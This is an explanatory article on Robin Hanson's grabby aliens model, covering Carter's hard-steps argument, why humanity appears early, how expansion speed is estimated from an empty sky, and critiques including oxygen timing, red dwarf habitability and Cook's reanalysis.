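# Grabby aliens: Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilizations

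## Why humans seem to have appeared early in the universe

The grabby aliens model is a theory of where and when technological civilizations arise in the universe and how far they spread. In the model, some civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and will fill the universe fairly soon by cosmic standards, leaving no empty space where new ones could arise. Humans appeared early, on this view, because a species like ours could not have arisen later. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, originated the theory, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) sets it out.

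The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, most of the time in which it could appear still lies ahead. Star formation peaked long ago, yet only about 8% of interstellar gas has turned into stars so far. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest can burn roughly two thousand times as long. Hanson and his coauthors' website, Grabby Aliens, puts the average star's lifetime at more than five trillion years. How early humans are depends on how fast the chance of advanced life grows with the time a planet has, and for that Hanson and his coauthors drew on a 1983 argument about evolution.

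### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

The better-known puzzle about aliens is why we haven't found any. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, since with so many stars and so many billions of years, somebody should have reached Earth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, introducing Hanson's model on his blog (*Once we can see them, it's too late*), noted that more than sixty years of searching have not produced one undisputed sign of an extraterrestrial civilization.

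Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and groups that expand tend to outnumber groups that stay put. Hanson (1998) therefore argued in *The Great Filter* that our descendants have more than a one in a thousand chance of starting, within a million years, an expansion at close to the speed of light. Such an expansion would rebuild planets and stars on a scale we could hardly miss. Our past light cone consists of all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. It contains roughly a billion trillion stars that could have produced such an expansion, but we see none.

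Hanson listed nine successive stages: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, big-brained tool users, where we are now, and colonization. One or more of these stages must be much less likely than it looks. He called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why the filter's location matters (Bostrom, in *Where are they*). We may already have passed the improbable stage, but if it lies ahead, nearly every civilization at our level fails. This is why Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the more of the filter must still be ahead of us. He also noted in passing that expansions might be under way outside our past light cone, where we could not yet know of them. The 2021 model builds on that possibility.

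Hanson and colleagues call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the regions it controls, and quiet if it fails at least one of those tests, as humanity does today. A quiet civilization could exist elsewhere in our galaxy without our noticing, so estimates of how many there are rely on methods like the Drake equation, which multiplies uncertain factors together. Loud civilizations should be easy to see, so we can use the fact that we see none as data.

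In the 2021 model, a grabby civilization is a loud civilization whose behaviour is simplified enough to simulate. It expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes its territory, never dies out unless another grabby civilization displaces it, and prevents new ones from arising there. S. Jay Olson had been fitting models of loud civilizations to the fact that we see none since 2015. Hanson and his coauthors replaced Olson's rather complicated assumption about when such civilizations arise with a much simpler rule.

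### Carter's hard steps

The rule comes from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter's *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), which begins with a coincidence. Evolution on Earth took about 4 Gyr to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 Gyr. The first figure is due to the complexity of living things and the second to the weakness of gravity, so the two need not be close.

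Carter considered how long evolution might typically need to produce observers. If it needed much less time than a star provides, we should have appeared early in the Sun's life, and we did not. If it needed about a star's lifetime, the match would be a coincidence. If it typically needs far longer, almost every planet runs out of time, and the few that succeed most likely do so well into the time available. Observers live only on those few planets, so they should all find roughly what we find. Carter concluded that civilizations like ours are exceedingly rare, even if planets like ours are common.

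The model divides evolution into steps and includes only the hard ones. A hard step is a necessary stage whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet has available. It has the same small chance of happening in each million years, and most planets become uninhabitable before it does.

Take a planet that stays habitable for a time T and needs a single hard step with an expected wait of a. The chance of success is 1 − e^(−T/a), which is very nearly T/a when T is much smaller than a. With 5 Gyr available and a wait of 100 Gyr, that comes to about 5%. Now add another hard step, which cannot begin until the first is complete. Each step contributes a factor of its own, and the need to do them in order halves the product. For n hard steps the chance is approximately

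P(T) ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Nobody knows the waits a₁, a₂ and so on, but they are fixed, so they cancel out when comparing planets that differ only in how long they stay habitable. With six hard steps (n = 6), a planet habitable for 50 Gyr is ten times as likely to pass each step as one habitable for 5 Gyr, and so a million times as likely to produce advanced life. With one hard step, it would be only ten times as likely.

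The probability given by the rule cannot exceed one, but it might reach one on planets that last for trillions of years. Advanced life would then typically appear on those planets earlier than it would without this limit, but still much later than we did.

On planets that complete all n hard steps, each step takes about the same time on average, however hard it is. Making a step harder makes success rarer but doesn't change the average timing on the planets that succeed. The expected waits are so long compared with the few billion years available that a step is as likely to happen at one moment in that period as at any other. Every way of dividing the available time T among the n waits and the time left over at the end is then equally likely, so by symmetry each of these n + 1 stretches averages T/(n + 1).

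Hanson illustrated this with locks. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and they take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when all five open in time, the two easiest locks take about their usual time and the one-hour lock takes 0.20 hours. The ten-hour and hundred-hour locks take 0.24 hours each, and 0.24 hours remain at the end.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. To become cancerous, a cell must collect several mutations, typically six or seven, each unlikely within a lifetime. Hanson and colleagues point out that data on when cancers appear confirm the power law. This is good evidence that the mathematics works where its assumptions hold, but whether the evolution of intelligence met those assumptions is disputed.

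### Counting the steps in Earth's history

Because the gaps are equal on average, the time left after the last hard step averages T/(n + 1), so a shorter remaining future suggests more hard steps. In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's remaining life, a period about as long as Earth's past, and estimated one or two hard steps. This surprised him because the fossil record seemed to him to show a long series of difficult innovations. He acknowledged that the estimate would be higher if Earth became uninhabitable sooner.

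By 2007, climate research suggested that the slowly brightening Sun may leave Earth only about 1 Gyr more of favourable conditions. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) therefore raised his estimate of the number of hard steps to between four and eight, with six as the best fit. His candidates were the origin of life (possibly on Mars), photosynthesizing bacteria about 3.5 Gyr ago, cells with nuclei by 1.8 Gyr ago and perhaps as early as 2.5, sexual reproduction about 1.2 Gyr ago, large animals about 0.6 Gyr ago, and civilization. The count is uncertain, since revising one figure from climate science roughly tripled it.

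Hanson and his coauthors estimate that Earth is habitable for about 5.4 Gyr in total. They compare the expected gap, 5.4/(e + 1) Gyr for e hard steps on Earth, with two observed durations. Earth has about 1.1 Gyr of habitability left for complex life, which gives e = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 Gyr to appear once Earth was habitable, which gives e = 12.5. Their middle estimate for e is at least 6.

The second estimate is imprecise. Geologists can only place the wait for first life between 0.2 and 0.8 Gyr, and that uncertainty alone moves the estimate from 26 down to 5.7. Even a perfectly measured gap would be a single draw from a distribution whose spread is nearly as large as its average.

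The power n used in the model can also differ from the number of hard steps on Earth. Slow but easy stages lower it by using up time. Hard steps still ahead of us would raise it, and so would hard steps before Earth if life began elsewhere and travelled here. The power tends to be higher for a whole galaxy, with its changing mix of planets, than for one planet. Hanson and his coauthors use n = 6, which they call conservative, and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

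### How early is 13.8 billion years?

The earliness calculation puts the power law together with astronomy. Let α(t) be the rate at which advanced life appears at time t after the Big Bang, assuming that nothing cuts the process short. Then

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ ρ(b) [H(L_max) − H(t − b)] db

Here b is the date a star forms, and the integral runs over all stars young enough at time t to contribute. The function ρ(b) is the formation rate of stars suitable for life. The term (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ is the power law expressed as a rate, so a planet's chance of finishing its last hard step rises steeply with its age. H(L) is the share of planets with lifetimes below L, so the square bracket gives the share that are still habitable at age t − b and have a total lifetime below L_max. This maximum planet lifetime is the longest that any planet stays suitable for advanced life. The constant q makes the total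 equal one.

Hanson and his coauthors assume that the formation of suitable stars peaked at 12 Gyr, much later than star formation in general, because exploding stars made the early universe dangerous for complex life. They vary the cap on planet lifetimes from 5 Gyr to 20,000 Gyr, about the life of the longest-lived stars. In some runs they also give heavier stars a large advantage, in case the planets of small stars are poor places for life.

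In this calculation, long-lived planets produce most of the advanced life. The number of planets with lifetimes below L grows roughly as the square root of L, and each planet's chance of producing advanced life grows as Lⁿ, so the total they produce grows roughly as Lⁿ⁺¹ᐟ². With n = 6 and a maximum planet lifetime of 1,000 Gyr, planets that last less than 10 Gyr produce about one part in ten trillion of all advanced life.

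The table gives today's percentile rank, that is, the share of all advanced life that would have appeared by now.

| Hard steps (n) | Maximum planet lifetime | Today's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Over 1,000 Gyr | Below 1%, with no penalty on small stars |
| 6 | 10 Gyr | Below 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | Below 10% |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | Below 8.4%, or 12.4% with small stars penalized |

Penalizing small stars changes little when the maximum planet lifetime exceeds a trillion years, and the rank stays below 1% for any n above 1.5. Moving the peak of suitable star formation back to 8 or 4 Gyr also makes only a modest difference. According to Hanson and colleagues, other researchers had missed how early we look because all but one of the earlier timing studies left out the power law.

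The paper's abstract overstates the result by claiming that more than 99% of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and planets last less than 50 Gyr. At n = 6 with a 10 Gyr cap, up to a tenth of advanced life could already have appeared, and a one-in-ten position needs little explanation. Humans look strikingly early only if planets can stay habitable well beyond the Sun's lifetime, so the argument depends heavily on whether small stars' planets are habitable.

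The calculation also implies that, if n is high, most stars whose planets have produced advanced life by today should be old, because many hard steps take a long time. Yet the Sun formed fairly late, 9.2 Gyr after the Big Bang. With a cap on planet lifetimes above about 20 Gyr, fewer than about 10% of those stars would have formed as late as the Sun unless n is about 4 or less. Hanson and his coauthors take this to favour either a low n or an earlier start for life around some older star.

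### Treating ourselves as a random draw

A low percentile is surprising only if our date is something like a random draw from all the dates at which advanced life appears. Carter stated this assumption explicitly, saying that we should think of ourselves as a random sample of comparable intelligent observers at other places and times. Philosophers have two main rules for this kind of reasoning, and the rules can lead to very different conclusions.

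Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers like you.

Suppose the universe is equally likely to be small, with one civilization like ours, or large, with ten, and that all these civilizations have the same population. If the reference class is civilizations like ours, SSA leaves the odds even, because you would find yourself in such a civilization in either case. Under SIA, you are equally likely to be in any of the eleven possible civilizations. Ten of them are in the large universe, so its probability is 10/11.

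Suppose the civilization in the small universe appears at 13.8 Gyr, while in the large universe one civilization appears then and nine appear much later. You learn that yours is an early one. Under SSA, this was certain in the small universe and had one chance in ten in the large one, so the odds shift to ten to one for the small universe. Under SIA, the same evidence exactly cancels the large universe's initial advantage, and the odds come out even. An early date is therefore evidence against a crowded future under SSA but neutral under SIA. The SSA argument against the large universe also depends on the reference class, and it disappears if the nine later civilizations are excluded, perhaps because their minds are too unlike ours.

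The earliness puzzle usually relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), treating humanity as a random draw from all advanced life. Hanson keeps this assumption but argues that later civilizations won't arise, because expanding civilizations will already have taken the places where they would have appeared.

### How the idea spread

Hanson dates the idea to 16 December 2020. In *An Adventure*, Hanson (2021) describes dropping most other work, publishing a series of posts on his blog Overcoming Bias from 21 December, and a week later using Twitter to offer coauthorship to strangers who could program the simulations. He took on Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. They released a preprint in February 2021, and the *Astrophysical Journal* published the final version on 30 November.

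Hanson presented the model in talks such as the Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* and later in long podcast interviews, including the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson* and the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them* (2022). Several YouTube channels made explanatory videos. Rational Animations made two, and Kurzgesagt made another. A forum post called *Kurzgesagt on Grabby Aliens* links to that video's sources. *What If Humanity Is Among The First Spacefaring Civilization*, from the physics series PBS Space Time, explains the paper clearly but mistakenly gives the paper's best guess for the number of hard steps as four to eight, which is Carter's range from 2007.

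## The case for grabby aliens: expanding civilizations set a deadline

The earliness calculation assumes that existing civilizations don't make new ones any less likely to appear. Hanson and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, expanding civilizations fill the empty space, and once it runs out, no new ones can appear. Any civilization that sees an apparently untouched universe, as ours does, must have appeared before that deadline.

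### The rules of the model

The model divides the universe into regions about the size of a galaxy. The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, where n is the power from the hard-steps argument and k is a constant that sets how rare such civilizations are. Each civilization expands in every direction at the same speed s, visibly changing its territory, until it meets another. No new grabby civilization can arise in a region that one has already reached.

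Other civilizations might still arise inside the territory, but they could see that they were inside it, so Hanson and colleagues don't count them as grabby. This assumption excludes the "zoo hypothesis", in which aliens surround us and hide. The model doesn't cover what happens after two grabby civilizations meet. They might fight or settle on a border.

The physicist S. Jay Olson introduced the geometry in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Civilizations appear at random points and grow as spheres, like bubbles in a boiling liquid. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2015) covered 81 scenarios with expansion speeds from 10% to 90% of lightspeed. Each scenario fixed how typical our date was, and Olson solved for the rate at which civilizations would have to appear to match. The scenarios allowed 4.5 to 6 Gyr for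 civilizations to evolve after Earthlike planets formed.

The power law that replaced this schedule in 2021 also makes our date look early. Olson used our date to limit how common expanding civilizations could be. Hanson and his coauthors do the same, but they also use expanding civilizations to explain our date.

### Why expect anyone to expand?

The main reason to expect expansion is that groups that expand tend to outnumber groups that stay put, as Hanson argued in 1998. This selection works regardless of what individuals want. For example, cane toads at the front of their spread across Australia have longer legs than those behind, because longer-legged toads move faster and get there first.

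A civilization could decide to stay at home, but the decision would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, points out that everyone would have to agree, since one group could start an expansion by launching a single fast spacecraft that can copy itself. Coordination is also harder over interstellar distances. Hanson and colleagues add that when many uncoordinated groups spread, some stop or turn back without halting the rest, so the overall front moves steadily. They grant that perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilizations ever start expanding, but those few would still have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

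Two arguments support the assumption of a single constant speed. A coasting spacecraft slows down relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands, but a civilization that stops, builds and launches again regains its speed with each launch. Olson also expects going faster to become steeply harder near some practical limit, which all advanced civilizations would discover and approach.

### Fitting the birth rate to our date

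Hanson and his coauthors estimate from Earth's history that n is about 6. To find the birth rate, they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise. They assume that humanity has some chance of producing a grabby civilization, that this would happen within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual. Ten million years is negligible compared with the age of the universe, so today's date would be close to the date at which our grabby civilization arose.

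The date at which we could give rise to a grabby civilization is informative even if we never do, provided that the chance of turning grabby doesn't depend on when a civilization arises, as the model assumes. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the 0.5 metres you manage on Earth. You could infer, without jumping, that gravity is about as strong as on Mars. Tristan Cook, who reanalysed the model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, objects to combining this kind of reasoning with an estimate of n based on Earth's remaining habitable time.

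The simulation places up to 100 million candidate births at random positions in a box, with dates drawn from the power law. It then deletes every candidate that an earlier civilization would already have reached, which is the case if the distance between the two is less than s times the time between them. The remaining candidates are the grabby civilizations. Distances are in units that stretch with the universe, so galaxies stay roughly in place.

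Halving the speed halves the distances between survivors but otherwise leaves the pattern of births unchanged, and changing k only rescales the pattern. The program therefore needs separate runs only for different values of n. To match a run to the real universe, it takes one survivor, sets its birth date to 13.8 Gyr and rescales the other dates to fit. It repeats this for each survivor, which amounts to assuming that humanity is equally likely to hold any rank from first to last. For n of 3 or more, this fixes the birth rate to within about a factor of two.

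Rational Animations shows an example in which civilizations expand at half the speed of light in a region containing 400 million galaxies. It ends with 87 grabby civilizations. The earliest have the largest territories, and later ones fill the gaps between them.

### Why an empty sky suggests fast expansion

The speed estimate comes from the fact that we see no altered regions. If light from a grabby civilization that arose at some past date has had time to reach us, the civilization began within a sphere around us whose radius is the distance light has travelled since that date. If the civilization itself, expanding at speed s, has also had time to reach us, it began within a smaller sphere whose radius is s/c times as large. The smaller sphere has (s/c)³ of the larger one's volume, whatever the date.

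If civilizations expand at half lightspeed, 12.5% of those whose light could have reached us would already be here, and the rest would be visible but not yet here. At nine tenths of lightspeed, 73% would already be here, and we could not have arisen. This simple calculation ignores civilizations that others would have prevented from arising.

The chance of seeing nothing also depends on how much of the universe such civilizations hold. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, found that if they hold a share h, someone in an empty region sees at least one with probability

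1 − (1 − h)^((c/s)³ − 1)

This holds whatever the schedule of births. The table works it out for a universe that is half full.

| Expansion speed | Share of origins in view whose owners would already be here | Chance of seeing at least one altered region |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of lightspeed | 1.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 99.2% |
| 75% | 42% | 61% |
| 90% | 73% | 23% |

The 2021 simulations, which do account for blocked births, also favour high speeds. By Rational Animations' reading of the results, when n is 8, an empty sky is about a hundred times less likely at an expansion speed of 10% of lightspeed than at 70%. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of lightspeed are strongly disfavoured, and conclude that grabby aliens expand at more than half of lightspeed. Most visible territories would look much larger than the full Moon, so small size could not explain why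 we haven't seen any.

### What the model predicts

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants, if they expand, would meet another grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. The average galaxy has about 100 million stars, a thousandth of the Milky Way's total, so each civilization would have as many stars as roughly 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways.

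Hanson and colleagues give detailed figures for two scenarios. The ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of grabby civilizations.

| | n = 6, half lightspeed | n = 12, three quarters of lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 15.3 to 21.2 Gyr | 13.5 to 16.0 Gyr |
| Wait until meeting another | 0.49 to 2.2 Gyr | 0.19 to 0.88 Gyr |
| Wait until seeing another | None | 0 to 0.43 Gyr |
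| Widest altered region in the sky at birth | About 8° to 52° | None to about 18° |
| Share of universe still empty at birth | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

A higher n squeezes the births into a shorter period, so civilizations are closer together and meet sooner. The slower scenario fits our situation less well, because at least three quarters of its civilizations can see another from the start and today's date falls in the earliest quarter of births. Its birth dates come out late because simulated time was matched to real time using only civilizations with empty skies, which tend to be early ones. In the faster scenario, today's date falls within the middle half of births and an empty sky is fairly common.

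These figures depend on two approximations. First, distances in the model universe grow as time to the power 2/3, although a power of 0.9 fits the first 20 Gyr better and would act like a higher n. Second, births follow a power law, which is least accurate if humanity is one of the first grabby civilizations to arise, so the predictions of the longest waits and the largest territories are the least reliable.

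### Can a future deadline explain a past event?

The deadline is a selection effect. Aliens who fill the universe a billion years from now cannot have made humans evolve sooner, but they do limit the dates at which an observer can find space still empty. Similarly, if a theatre locks its doors at eight, that explains why everyone in the audience arrived before eight, even though it didn't make anyone arrive sooner.

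This reply depends on treating our date as a draw from the dates of all such observers. The deadline doesn't make Earth more likely to produce a civilization by 13.8 Gyr, so it doesn't explain why evolution here took as long as it did.

### Does an empty sky count against such aliens?

Seeing no aliens is evidence against expanding civilizations, but also evidence that any that do exist expand fast. Suppose you start with equal confidence in three possibilities: no expanding civilizations, civilizations that expand at half lightspeed, and civilizations that expand at nine tenths of lightspeed. Suppose also that expanders, if they exist, hold half the universe. The chance of an empty sky is then 100% with no expanders, 0.8% with slow ones and 77% with fast ones. After seeing an empty sky, you would put 56% on no expanders, 0.4% on slow ones and 43% on fast ones. Your confidence that expanders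 exist has fallen from 67% to 44%, but if they do exist, they are almost certainly fast.

The empty sky therefore cannot support the model by itself, and the case for grabby aliens is only as strong as the case that we are early. As Aaronson notes, we know more than that we see no aliens. In his blog post *Frank's Book of Little Aliens*, Hanson adds our early date and the timing of life on Earth. If our date were ten times less likely without expanders than with them, the final probabilities in the example would be 88% for fast expanders and 11% for no expanders.

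The inference that civilizations expand quickly also depends on how we reason about observers. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply the self-indication assumption (SIA). Slow expansion leaves more room for observers like us, so SIA multiplies the weight on each speed s by 1/s³. Someone evenly split between 10% and 90% of lightspeed would become 99.9% confident in the slower speed. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would raise the estimated speed again, but only enough to restore the even split.

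In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), the astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis reach grabby aliens by a different argument. They treat civilizations as a population that occupies and vacates places at steady rates. If λ is the birth rate divided by the death rate, the occupied share settles at λ/(1 + λ). Since λ could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the share is probably close to zero or close to one, and our surroundings don't look full. Grabby aliens would allow a nearly full universe, because we could only have arisen in a part they had not reached. Kipping and Lewis see a tension between this explanation and the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The tension is mild if the universe is only 40–50% full, since an empty region would then not be unusual.

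### Could expansion be invisible?

The speed estimate fails if expanding civilizations don't visibly change their territory. They might stay hidden to avoid provoking rivals they have not yet found, and leave young worlds alone to study them. They could let life evolve there and step in only when a newcomer threatened to become a competitor. A faction that wanted to become visible would face a much larger majority able to stop it. Such aliens would leave room for many more observers like us than grabby ones would, so both SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) can favour the idea that we live among them.

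Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that expansion would be quiet because it would take few resources. Once AI can run and repair industry away from the home planet, a civilization can spread by sending small machines instead of settlers. A 10 kg probe at 1% of lightspeed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. It might store a backup of the civilization's knowledge or observe living planets, neither of which requires rebuilding stars. Ivliev expects such probes to hibernate for long periods and to limit their own copying, since uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. If so, the lack of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding within our past light cone.

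Both versions have trouble explaining why we appeared so early, which the model was meant to explain. If quiet aliens let new civilizations arise in their territory, they set no deadline that would account for our early date. They could start blocking new life later, perhaps after meeting a rival, but that is an extra assumption. Ivliev also thinks that even quiet probes should have left traces near us by now, and concludes that no old civilization capable of sending them arose within reach of the Solar System.

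Hanson and colleagues also consider a milder case, in which altered regions look only slightly different from afar but we would notice if we were inside one. The deadline still holds in this case, but the speed estimate is lost. Astronomers could then search for the borders of these regions, which would appear as faint circles or long arcs in the sky. If civilizations expanded more slowly, we would see more of these regions. In a half-full universe, Olson's formulas give an average of about five visible regions if expansion is at half the speed of light and 44 if it is at a quarter. These figures are somewhat too high because they count some civilizations born inside existing territory.

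### What galaxy surveys have ruled out

A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off the energy again as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. The G-HAT survey looked for this heat in data from the WISE space telescope. It covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies, by Olson's count, and found no clear case. Ivliev still relied on this result in June 2026. The result is good evidence that few if any nearby galaxies have a civilization using most of their starlight, but it doesn't exclude civilizations that use only a little.

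It also provides little evidence about grabby aliens, who should be much farther away. In nearly all of Olson's 81 scenarios, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away, and often much farther, to expect to see even one expanding civilization. A better test would be to search for whole clusters of altered galaxies billions of light-years away. Olson and Ord leave open what share of the expanding civilizations on our past light cone astronomers should already have detected. The smaller that share, the less we can infer about their speed from having seen none.

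## The case that earliness points elsewhere

Humanity looks early only if evolution needed several hard steps, the planets of long-lived stars can produce civilizations, and the date we appeared is a random draw from the dates of all civilizations. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions. If any is false, we may not need a deadline to explain when we appeared.

### Did evolution need hard steps?

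Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that the evolution of intelligent life needed no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, they examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 Gyr, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and his coauthors grant that this pattern fits the hard-steps model, but argue that an event that happened only once need not have been improbable.

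Other instances may have left no trace. Biologists long thought that only one lineage of cells had ever turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of itself, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of this second origin. The first success can also prevent a second. Early oxygen producers may have outcompeted any rivals, and the oxygen they released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

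If the steps were easy, something else must have delayed us. Mills and colleagues point mainly to a lack of oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53–59% of today's level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need about 88%. Humans therefore could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history, even if they could have evolved easily.

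This explanation can't account for the timing of the first life or of the photosynthesis that produced the oxygen. It also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, since otherwise that rise would be a hard step of geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues, who don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, propose to test it by looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older ones.

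Without hard steps, each suitable planet would produce a civilization after perhaps 4 or 5 Gyr. Civilizations would then appear at dates that follow star formation, and our date would be ordinary. But if suitable planets are common, many civilizations should be far older than ours, which makes it harder to explain why we see none. Mills and colleagues note that radio searches have covered very little of the search space. That may explain why we have not found quiet civilizations, but not why no expanding one has taken over the Solar System.

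A planet's mass, composition and orbit may instead determine from the start whether complex life can arise there. Hanson and colleagues call such a hurdle a "try-once" step, and in their model it makes civilizations rarer without raising the power n. If very few planets start with the right conditions and evolution is easy on those that do, the universe could look empty even though we appeared at an ordinary time.

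### Are the planets of red dwarfs habitable?

Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars and can burn for trillions of years. If their planets are unsuitable for advanced life, the calculation would no longer include most of the civilizations expected to arise later.

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) can check some of these planets for air. Astronomers measure how much infrared light vanishes when a planet passes behind its star, and a large drop suggests a hot, bare surface. *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) counts nine planets cooler than about 430 °C with such published measurements, and seven of those planets look airless.

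Most of the planets observed so far receive intense radiation, so they provide little evidence about milder ones. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) presents the first results of a 500-hour survey that will include more temperate planets. According to *Veiled in Starlight* (2026), JWST can study the atmospheres of only six known rocky planets in the habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on the surface, and contamination from the stars' light makes the measurements difficult. One of the most promising is TRAPPIST-1 e, which is about Earth's size. In December 2025, *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) still described the state of its atmosphere as unknown.

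Even with an atmosphere, such a planet might lack the light for complex life. Soliz and Welsh (2026), in *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life*, imagine the young Earth in the orbit of TRAPPIST-1 e. It would get about 0.9% of the light that oxygen-producing photosynthesis normally uses. On Earth, oxygen took about 0.7 Gyr to build up after this kind of photosynthesis began. If production falls in proportion to the light, the same buildup would take 63 Gyr, and animals would take about 235 Gyr to appear.

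If the bacteria are adapted to dim, red light, these figures fall to 1–5 Gyr and 4–13 Gyr. Soliz and Welsh still think oxygen would never build up, because bacteria that photosynthesize without releasing oxygen could use 22 times as much light and would probably dominate. Their conclusion depends on that competition, because slow oxygen production alone would only delay animals, and the star will last for trillions of years.

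*Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its simulations, ultraviolet light from TRAPPIST-1 drives chemical reactions that help oxygen accumulate in a planet's air. Once photosynthesis began, oxygen could reach the level that oxygen-breathing life needs much sooner than it did on Earth. The study does not settle how well photosynthesis would work on such a planet.

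Another argument starts from the star we orbit. In *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021), Kipping asked why our sun isn't a red dwarf and put the odds of this happening by luck at about one in a hundred. Kipping's *Solar Hegemony* (2025) also accounts for how early we appeared. It simulates a million stars, each able to host observers from 3 billion years after its birth. The evidence favours some limit on habitability over luck by about 1,600 to 1. In the main version of the analysis, stars below 0.45 solar masses probably have no observers, which would exclude about 75% of all stars.

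Kipping found that short planet lifetimes alone don't explain the evidence well. They could explain why we don't live in the distant future, but not why we orbit a yellow star, since red dwarfs outnumber other stars even today. A deadline set by aliens, which Kipping's model doesn't include, has the same weakness.

Hanson and colleagues reply that these objections depend on the assumption that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds have few of the problems of dry planets around red dwarfs, and they make up a large share of all planets. Nobody knows whether an ocean world can produce a civilization, but under the power law even a few long-lived planets that can would matter. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for 1,000 Gyr is a trillion times as likely to succeed as one habitable for 10 Gyr. If only one red dwarf planet in a billion lasted that long, those planets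 would still produce far more civilizations than all the planets of Sun-like stars.

Dim light would reduce this advantage. If each hard step took 110 times as long on a planet with 0.9% of Earth's usable light, the planet would have to last 110 times as long to have the same chance. Still, the objection works only if almost no long-lived planets are suitable, and finding a handful of bare rocks is weak evidence for that.

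### Cook's reanalysis

Tristan Cook's 2022 reanalysis compares these explanations in one model with eight uncertain quantities. Four describe evolution: the number of hard steps, their typical difficulty, how long the easy steps take, and the chance of passing every try-once step. Two describe habitability: the maximum planet lifetime and how early the universe became suitable for life. The last two are the share of civilizations that become grabby and how fast they expand.

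Cook started from three sets of prior beliefs, called bullish, balanced and bearish. The bullish set expects the fewest hard steps and therefore the most civilizations. Cook then took account of our date, Earth's age, its remaining billion or so years of habitability, and the absence of visible grabby aliens. How much each possible universe gains from this evidence depends on the rule for reasoning about observers:

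SSA: weight ∝ (civilizations like ours) / (all civilizations in the reference class)

SIA: weight ∝ (civilizations like ours)

Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a reference class of civilizations that have not become grabby. Cook ran this version, an SSA version whose reference class includes everyone, and a version that uses the self-indication assumption (SIA). The table gives the probability under each version that we are alone in the observable universe.

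| Rule | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, civilizations not yet grabby | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, all observers | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SIA | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

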